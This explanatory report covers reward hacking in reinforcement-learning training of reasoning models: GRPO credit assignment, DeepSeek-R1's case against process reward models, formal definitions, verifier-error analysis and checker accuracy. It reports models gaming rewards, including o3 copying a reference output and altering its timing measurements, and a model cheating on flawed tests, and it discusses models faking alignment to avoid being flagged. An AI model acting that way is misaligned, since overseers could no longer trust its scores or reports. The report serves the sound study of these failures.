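# Reward hacking in reasoning training and the difficulty of rewarding individual logical steps

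## How language models are trained to reason by reward

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers now make such models largely by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts many questions, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely.

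The method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Its weakness is that the check is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to pass it without reasoning correctly. This is called reward hacking. Rewarding each logical step, instead of only the final answer, is hard to do, though it seems like the natural remedy. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave a short and influential explanation of why it is hard.

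### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses, and training changes only those probabilities. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe how the policy generates a response token by token. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added.

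A round begins with a question, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The training software samples several responses from the policy, which differ because the sampling is random. A verifier then accepts or rejects each response. In mathematics, the verifier is often a short program. The one in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), for example, extracts the final answer from a response, compares it with a reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier can run the code against a set of tests. The software then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make accepted responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, and moves on to other questions.

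*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers had previously relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict which responses people prefer and use its scores as the reward. The Tulu 3 team replaced that second model with a function that checks each response and awards 10 points if it is correct and none otherwise. Adding the learned model's scores to the verified reward gave noisier results than verification alone. The gains were modest at that stage, with the team's 8-billion-parameter model rising from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists RLVR as the newest of the main ways to refine a model after its initial training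 on text.

### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself. If the policy already solves a question nine times in ten, one more success is hardly news, whereas a success on a question it nearly always fails is worth learning from. So the update needs a baseline. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets one by training another network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from a partly written response. Shao and colleagues introduced a cheaper substitute in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): sample a group of responses to the same question and use the group's own average. This is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each response receives an advantage:

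advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight responses and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. An accepted response lies 0.75 above the mean and a rejected one 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted response therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This follows the convention in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead would shrink both figures slightly.)

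The advantages change with the difficulty of the question. If the verifier had accepted only one of the eight responses, that response would have received +2.65 and the rest −0.38. If it had accepted seven, the one rejected response would have received −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update (*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, 2026). The policy therefore learns only from questions where the verifier accepts some responses and rejects others. An accepted response receives a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are accepted, whether or not the verifier was right to accept it.

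According to *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training for long tasks, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its likelihood unchanged. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. In the example, +1.73 goes to the decisive line of algebra, the filler before it, and any wrong step that didn't spoil the final answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, when rewards depend only on the finished output, the method separates good responses from bad ones but cannot separate good tokens from bad ones within a response. The method therefore leaves open the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding how much of a reward each part of a response deserves.

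Training can work under such a blunt rule because its effects average out over many groups of responses. If a verbal habit appears equally often in accepted and rejected responses, training strengthens and weakens it about equally. Training strengthens habits that appear more often in accepted responses, even if they aren't habits of correct reasoning.

### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

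An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, or on whether the finished work passes a check. A process reward goes to individual steps of the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural-language task, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated it with harder problems and far more human labels. One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues gave their human labellers shows the difference well. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A sound solution runs:

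1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 14.
5. So x = 14.

An outcome reward compares 14 with the reference answer and returns 1, without checking lines 1 to 4. A process reward scores each of the five lines. All five scores are good here, so the two rewards give much the same information about this solution. The information differs when a solution contains an error. Suppose a response multiplies out the bracket wrongly and writes 5x = 6x − 7 in line 4. It may then carry the error through to x = 7, or it may still write x = 14, perhaps because a second error cancels the first.

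| Line 4 | Line 5 | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 | x = 14 | 1 | every line correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 7 | 0 | lines 1–3 correct, error at line 4 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | x = 14 | 1 | lines 1–3 correct, error at line 4 |

In the second row, an outcome reward under GRPO makes three correct lines less likely along with the incorrect one. In the third row, it makes the incorrect algebra more likely. A process reward would penalize line 4 in both cases, providing the credit assignment that the outcome reward lacks.

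Individual steps are harder to score than final answers. A few lines of code can compare a final answer with the correct one, but Lightman and colleagues found no comparably simple way to automate the checking of steps, so they paid people to do it. Paying people to read millions of training responses would be too expensive, so the usual solution is a process reward model (PRM), a second language model that learns from labelled examples to score each step of a solution. This reintroduces a learned judge, which RLVR had removed from training. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable and hard to hack as long as the verifier is trustworthy, but sparse. Process rewards are denser, but the models that supply them can be biased, badly calibrated and open to hacking.

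GRPO can use either outcome or process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* described a process version, in which a PRM scores every step and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. The outcome version in that paper also took its rewards from a learned model. Less than a year later, DeepSeek had stopped using learned rewards for reasoning.

### The reward design of DeepSeek-R1

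DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The main sources are a technical report, DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-R1*, and an article published in *Nature* that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Both describe two models. R1-Zero is the purer experiment because the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had only learned to continue text, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. R1 is more polished and went through further stages of training.

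For each update of R1-Zero, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, that made about 5.3 million scored responses, many of them thousands of tokens long. GRPO penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy, but the team set the penalty low and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, so the model could end up far from where it began. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

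The reward was the sum of two equally weighted, rule-based parts. The accuracy reward checked whether the answer was correct. For mathematics, the model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer. For competition programming, the code had to pass test cases. The format reward checked whether the response enclosed its reasoning in the designated tags. It therefore required a chain of thought, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

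The training questions had to suit the reward. DeepSeek-AI describes 26,000 mathematics questions in its training data, and the answer to each is a number, an expression or an equation. The team left out proofs, a large part of mathematics in which the reasoning is itself the answer, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

Guo and colleagues used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, whether to judge outcomes or steps, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. A reward model also needs retraining as the policy changes, which takes computing power and complicates the procedure. The team left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might keep the model from finding better ones.

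DeepSeek-AI still used reward models in the later stages of R1's training to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, which no rule could assess. The team limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates because it had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI also counts a language model that compares a short answer with a known correct one as a robust verifier, alongside programs that apply fixed rules. For reasoning, the team distrusted models that have to judge quality without a reference, and a judge of intermediate steps usually has no reference.

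### Three objections to process reward models

In the technical report, DeepSeek-AI lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It calls the idea reasonable but names three limitations.

A fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. The solution to the fraction problem divides neatly into lines because Lightman and colleagues had trained their model to write that way. In a long chain of thought, however, R1-Zero may try an approach, break off with "wait", start again from the original equation and return to an earlier idea, and there is no obvious rule for where one step ends and the next begins.

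Even when the steps are marked off, it is hard to determine whether a given step is correct. According to the report, labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people do not scale. The team describes a related problem when explaining why it prefers GRPO to PPO: a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it first wrote, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward.

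The last objection is that a model-based judge of steps "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the judge to keep up takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. This objection is independent of the other two, because a judge could score well-defined steps fairly accurately on ordinary solutions and still fail once training pushes the model toward responses the judge overrates. It applies only to judges that are learned models, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of step checks.

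The passage gives no measurements to support these claims. Part of the objection is that a PRM's advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computation it added, though DeepSeek-AI grants that a PRM is good at picking the best of several finished responses and at guiding a search. This matches earlier evidence from Lightman and colleagues, who solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems by using a PRM to choose among many sampled solutions. They deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the PRM's scores. Choosing among a fixed model's responses puts much less optimization pressure on a PRM than training a model to raise its scores.

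Before listing its failures, the team also cautioned that its lack of success does not mean the approaches cannot produce effective reasoning models. The three objections are thus premises in an argument, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The rest of this report takes them in order, after a closer look at what goes wrong when only the answer earns a reward.

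## What reward hacking is and when training produces it

A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. For example, developers treat passing unit tests as a proxy for working code, and a model can learn to pass the tests with code that doesn't work (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The term is also used more loosely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists reward overoptimization, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization as synonyms or closely related terms. These are different faults, and a better verifier fixes only some of them.

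### A definition that compares two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training uses. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

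In words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but is not hackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

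Harmless omissions like the missing kitchen are rare. The robot had only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The reason is that a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions increase fastest in different directions, and neither is constant, there is a direction in which one increases and the other decreases.

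Because a language model samples its answers at random, a verifier used in RLVR is hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. Suppose one policy is correct 40% of the time and otherwise gives answers the verifier rejects, while a second policy always gives the wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average reward from 0.4 to 1 and lowers correctness from 0.4 to 0.

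Almost every practical verifier is therefore hackable, so we learn little about a particular verifier by calling it hackable. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a harmful change of policy exists, not whether training would find it. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in which optimizing hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Suppose correctness climbs from 30% to 50% during training, then falls to 35% while the reward keeps rising. The fall counts as hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under this one, because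 the final policy is still better than the original. For studying training, it seems more useful to compare policies along the way, as Skalse and colleagues' definition does, since a developer would have wanted to stop at 50%.

### Mistakes, noise, tampering and wrong goals

Reward hacking is a change in the policy in which training raises the reward by making accepted errors more common, without improving performance on the intended task. An accepted error is a response containing an error that the verifier accepts, even if the error was accidental, as when a second slip in the fraction problem cancels the first and the answer still comes out as 14. One such response is not reward hacking by itself. When the verifier rejects a wrong answer, training makes that answer less likely.

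Random errors by the verifier do not create this danger. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. A policy that is correct with probability c earns an average reward of c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c. This rises only when c rises, so the policy has nothing to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the question or response. A systematic error depends on other features of the response, as when a verifier accepts anything containing a certain word, and a policy can learn to trigger it. In the paper's experiments, moderate random noise mostly delayed training, while systematic false acceptances could stall or ruin it.

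Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that holds the score. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025), a forum post, describes a case from a test of OpenAI's o3. The model had to write a program for a numerical task and was scored on the program's running time. In one attempt it copied the reference solution's output, and it later altered the time measurements so that it could record any duration it chose. A stricter check might have stopped the copying, but to protect the clock, the testers would have had to deny the model access to it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering whose effects it can observe. A model that only writes text for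 a separate program to grade has little opportunity to tamper.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalised repeatedly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler case, in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin but learns to go to the end of the level, because collecting the coin and reaching the end coincided in training.

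Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in arithmetic without any reward training. They gave a language model ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied, "What's 6?" This kind of failure differs from hacking in the measured reward. The sphere agent's reward collapsed along with its performance, whereas a hacking policy's reward stays high. A more accurate verifier would not have helped the sphere agent, because its reward was already correct. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, training in more varied situations removed the fault.

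### Hard cases for the definition

A policy answering yes-or-no logic questions might reason soundly 40% of the time and fail to reach an answer the rest of the time. Suppose training turns it into a policy that always guesses, and the verifier accepts half of its answers. If the intended task is to give right answers, performance has improved from 40% to 50% and there is no hacking. If the task is to derive the answer, performance has fallen from 40% to zero even though the reward rose. Applying the definition of reward hacking therefore requires someone to specify the true reward first. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the two tasks, because a lucky guess earns as much as a real solution.

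Cheating can also appear when no reward favours it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave the model GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included an incorrect test, so a solution could pass every test only if it was tailored to the incorrect one. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. The researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in total, removed that instruction from the prompt, and trained the model to imitate them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before this training.

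The likely cause is the reasoning in the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training on the same data lowered the cheating rate of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, but by less than ordinary training on honest solutions did. Azarbal and colleagues concede that this behavior is not reward hacking under a definition that requires a flawed training reward.

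*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), another forum post, proposes calling what training against a flawed reward produces "misspecified-reward exploitation" and cheating on a task as the user stated it "task gaming". Flattery that a preference model happens to reward is exploitation without task gaming. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, notes in a footnote quoted in a comment under the post that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so cheating on them is only evidence of what the models learned in training. The o3 case above is such evidence. Skalse and colleagues' definition fits the exploitation of a training reward, which is the sense in which training produces reward hacking.

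Reward hacking does not require the model to represent the exploit as an exploit. In a standard example, a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups, and it need not have had any notion of a race. A commenter on the post about perfect labels argues that training selects a policy that scores well, which does not mean that the policy tries to score well. The commenter compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them try to have as many children as possible. Intent still matters for detection. In its copying attempt, o3 labelled its method a "cheating route" in a code comment, and a monitor could have looked for such words. A policy that learned an exploit without representing it as one may leave no such trace.

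### Overoptimization of a learned reward

The best-known measurements of a proxy reward diverging from the true reward predate RLVR. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied learned reward models, which imitate human preferences. Collecting enough human judgments to track the true reward would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons between responses. They then trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

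The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β postpones the decline. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty on the KL divergence did not, in their set-up, improve the gold score available at a given distance. It acted like stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, and that later work saw the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences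 without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues also showed that simple noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, but if the variances are equal, the gold score still rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must have errors that the policy can learn to exploit, such as a verifier's systematic mistakes. The fixed programs that DeepSeek preferred for reasoning cannot drift or misjudge tone, but they can still accept wrong responses.

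### Correct responses and accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what training does with those responses. They sort everything a policy might write into correct responses, accepted errors (which they also call hacks) and rejected responses. The policy produces a correct response with probability p_G and an accepted error with probability p_H. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, which is also the average reward. The hacked share, q = p_H/p, is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.

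| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, p_G | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Accepted errors, p_H | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Rejected responses | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance (average reward), p | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.25 | 0.69 |

In this invented example the reward doubles while correctness falls by a sixth. A developer who plots the reward sees a successful run.

To find when this happens, write correctness as p_G = p(1 − q) and differentiate:

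dp_G/dt = (1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt.

The term (1 − q) · dp/dt is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The term p · dq/dt is the correctness lost because a larger part of what it accepts is wrong. Correctness falls exactly when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The same calculation works for the table if we set p and 1 − q to the averages of their values before and after. Higher acceptance adds 0.53 × 0.40 = 0.21 and the shift toward errors subtracts 0.60 × 0.44 = 0.26, which gives the observed loss of 0.05.

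Moya and colleagues prove that this inequality holds at some moment in a training run if and only if the run contains a pair of policies of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe, where the later policy has higher reward and lower correctness. They model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Acceptance therefore rises whenever the parameters move, so any fall in correctness comes with a rise in reward.

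A growing hacked share does not by itself show that the policy has become worse at the task. If p_G had risen to 0.35 and p_H to 0.45, the reward would still have doubled and the hacked share would have risen from 0.25 to 0.56, but the policy would be better at the task than before because p_G had increased.

### What makes the hacked share grow

The verifier gives a correct response and an accepted error the same reward, so it is not obvious why training should favour errors. The answer depends on how a change in the model's parameters affects each group. For correct responses, let s_G be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Define s_H in the same way for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. Moya and colleagues show that training moves the parameters along

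g = p(1 − p) [(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].

The ratio p_H/p_G grows when this movement favours accepted errors over correct responses, that is, when the dot product of s_H − s_G with g is positive. Multiplying out gives the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio changes:

p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The term q‖s_H − s_G‖² is the hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training pushes harder toward them as that share grows. The other term, (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N), is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that distinguish correct responses from rejected ones also distinguish accepted errors from correct responses. In a rule-learning task, for example, correct responses fit the given examples better than rejected ones do, and a response that merely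 lists the examples' labels fits them perfectly. If correct responses differ from rejected ones by careful work that accepted errors lack, leakage is negative and opposes the hack bias.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit, a small learning problem where the policy sees a prompt, picks one response from a fixed set and receives a reward. Acceptance began at two thirds and the hacked share at 0.3, which made the initial hack bias 1.2. Between runs, they changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With leakage of −1, which the hack bias just outweighs, correctness rose for a while before falling. With leakage of −3, reward and correctness rose together throughout. All three runs began with the same reward and correctness, so a developer could not have used either starting value to predict which runs would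 lose correctness.

The outcome also depended on the initial hacked share. With the leakage held at −1, a share of 0.1 led to improvement throughout, while a share of 0.5 led to decline throughout.

In an even simpler model, one prompt has just three possible responses, one from each group, and each response has its own adjustable parameter. The logarithm of p_H/p_G then changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the more common accepted response gains on the other. Starting from p_G = 0.30 and p_H = 0.10, the hacked share would shrink throughout training. For hacked responses to start out less common than correct ones and overtake them, as in the invented example, the responses must share parameters, so that learning one affects the others. In a language model, responses share nearly all their parameters.

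### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues show that training logs don't guarantee that a developer can detect reward hacking, even if the logs record every prompt, response, verifier decision, parameter value and gradient.

A verifier could make the same decisions in two possible worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. If training starts in both worlds from the same policy with the same random choices, the policy produces the same first response, the verifier returns the same reward, and the software makes the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the complete training records are identical. Any alarm computed from the record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

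Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify which ones. If the accepted responses were labelled right or wrong and every label were then swapped, the record would fit both labellings, so a guess about any one response would be right under one and wrong under the other. Automatic correction that relies on the record alone fails for the same reason, because an update that reduces errors under one labelling reduces correct responses under the other.

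The same result applies to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy. If the KL divergence from the reference is K, the probability of accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2), or 0.1 when K is 0.02. But this limits decreases in that probability as well as increases.

These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every labelling the verifier allows, with no prior knowledge of which responses are correct. Real monitors usually have some of this knowledge. Someone who knows arithmetic can see that a line in an accepted solution is false, and any programmer would suspect a program that returns memorized test outputs. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out the labellings on which their proofs rely. Their result still implies that more data from the same verifier will not settle which responses are correct. The extra information has to come from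 another source, such as a sound check of individual reasoning steps.

### Audits and the language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues use audits, which reveal whether accepted responses are truly correct. From the audited errors, the training software estimates the direction in which p_H, the probability of accepted errors, grows, and it subtracts a step in that direction from the ordinary update. This correction can also suppress correct responses, because both kinds of response depend on the same parameters. The projected version therefore removes the part of the correction that would change p, the total probability of acceptance. Since p = p_G + p_H, any probability that the remaining correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover the errors the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's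 influence on the update.

They tried both versions on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier checked only the last two digits, so for every prompt it would accept one correct string and 1,023 wrong ones. The prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the verifier would accept a copy of the hint even though it was wrong.

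Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected demonstrations. They then ran GRPO five times for each method, with 20 rounds and 320 sampled responses per run. The table gives average percentages on test prompts for a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hint-copying and 40% rejected demonstrations.

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted in total |
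|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| GRPO alone | 2.2 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| With plain correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.4 | 1.2 | 99.7 |
| With projected correction, all audited | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.9 |
| With plain correction, about one in four audited | 96.1 | 3.4 | 99.5 |
| With projected correction, about one in four audited | 95.2 | 4.4 | 99.5 |

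GRPO alone brought the reward close to its maximum and nearly eliminated correct answers. This happened in all five runs, and again when training started from a second mixture of demonstrations, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. With audits, the same amount of sampling produced a model that was almost always right. For the projected correction, auditing only a quarter of accepted responses kept most of the benefit and reduced the labels per run from 293 to about 72. The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. It raised correctness sooner, reaching 85.0% after five rounds on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the plain correction, but the plain correction finished at least as well.

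The experiment shows that ordinary GRPO can rapidly amplify an exploit. But the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, and copying was already more common than solving when reinforcement learning began, so the experiment does not show a model discovering an exploit. The audits were also ideal, because the program had the correct string and could label every answer exactly. In mathematics, a final answer can often be audited exactly, but auditing the reasoning requires a person or system that can judge the steps, and judging steps was DeepSeek's second difficulty.

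### How far the assumptions carry

The analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed. In practice, a developer who notices an exploit may add tests during a run, so the verifier starts rejecting some errors it used to accept, even though the policy hasn't changed. The equations apply only between these changes, when the policy can still learn whatever errors the current tests miss.

The assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response is more fragile, since a program that compares answers may reject a right one for its format. Total correctness then includes correct responses that receive no reward. Suppose a policy gives accepted correct responses 30% of the time, rejected correct responses 20% of the time and accepted errors 10% of the time. If training changes these rates to 38%, 5% and 5%, the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and accepted errors halve, but total correctness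 falls from 50% to 43%. When the verifier rejects some correct responses, training can therefore reduce total correctness even as accepted errors become rarer, and the guarantee for audits does not cover this case. The explanation of what makes the hacked share grow still applies among accepted responses.

Gradient flow is also an idealization, because real training takes finite steps based on noisy samples. The condition for growth describes the policy at one moment, so a hacked share that is rising now may not keep rising. All the quantities are averages over prompts, so they can hide that a policy is improving on some questions while learning to cheat on others.

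### Why it matters beyond the task

The larger worry for alignment is that a model that learns to exploit its reward may misbehave in other ways too. Moya and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) among the evidence that learned hacking can generalize to tampering or broader misalignment. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* notes that a model that became misaligned partway through training, and understood its situation, might stop cheating and pretend to be aligned so that developers would not flag it. However, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes an analysis of a model that took misaligned actions, whose evaluators ran some of the tests from the MacDiarmid paper and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. Wider misbehaviour is thus a serious possibility but not an automatic result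 of reward hacking.

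## Errors in automatic checks of mathematical answers

Moya and colleagues deliberately built a flawed verifier that checked only two digits of the answer. The checks that developers use in mathematics compare the whole answer with a known correct one, but they are still often wrong. Programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, while language models acting as judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer.

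### Extracting and comparing an answer

After a program extracts the final answer, it has to compare that answer with the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists the usual methods: matching text after standardizing its format, allowing a small numerical tolerance, and using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

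A program that compares a model's answer with a reference answer can reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a question asks for an angle, the reference answer is π/4, and the program rejects the model's answer of 45°. Adding rules to the program would help only up to a point, since a rule that treated 45 and π/4 as equal would be wrong in any question that isn't about angles.

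Extraction fails when a response offers several answers. Suppose a response to the fraction problem puts the correct answer, 14, in one box and then 7 in another. A program that reads only the last box rejects the response, while one that looks for a match in any box accepts it. A policy trained with the second program could raise its reward by listing guesses. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on MATH, a common set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

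A language model used as a judge can handle both cases by reading the response and deciding whether it agrees with the reference. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that some of these judges accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer.

### How accurate the checks are on fixed responses

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, generated two responses to each question and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then tested three widely used checking programs on the responses of a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the simplest program accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and the other two about 92 to 93%. The programs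 accepted between 78% and 88% of correct answers on the most difficult set, and between 35% and 58% on general science questions. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

Judge models look much better on this kind of test. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. The answers were split equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and short texts. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly and GPT-4o 93.2%. Math-Verify, one of the programs that Huang and colleagues tested, scored 45.9% overall, with 83.6% on numbers and 8.6% on short texts.

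Strictness cannot explain the program's score of 8.6%, because rejecting every answer would score 50% on this benchmark. When the program could not parse an answer, the evaluation probably counted an error instead of a rejection. Zhao and colleagues later reported 67.0% for Math-Verify on the same benchmark, which is still far below the judges' scores.

A harder version of the benchmark contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on it, while a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%, because 709 of the responses are wrong. Zhao and colleagues report a higher score for GPT-4o, 84.3%, and 76.0% for Math-Verify. Yan and colleagues also found that Llama-4-Scout's accuracy on the ordinary benchmark fell from 90% to 74% without the reference answer.

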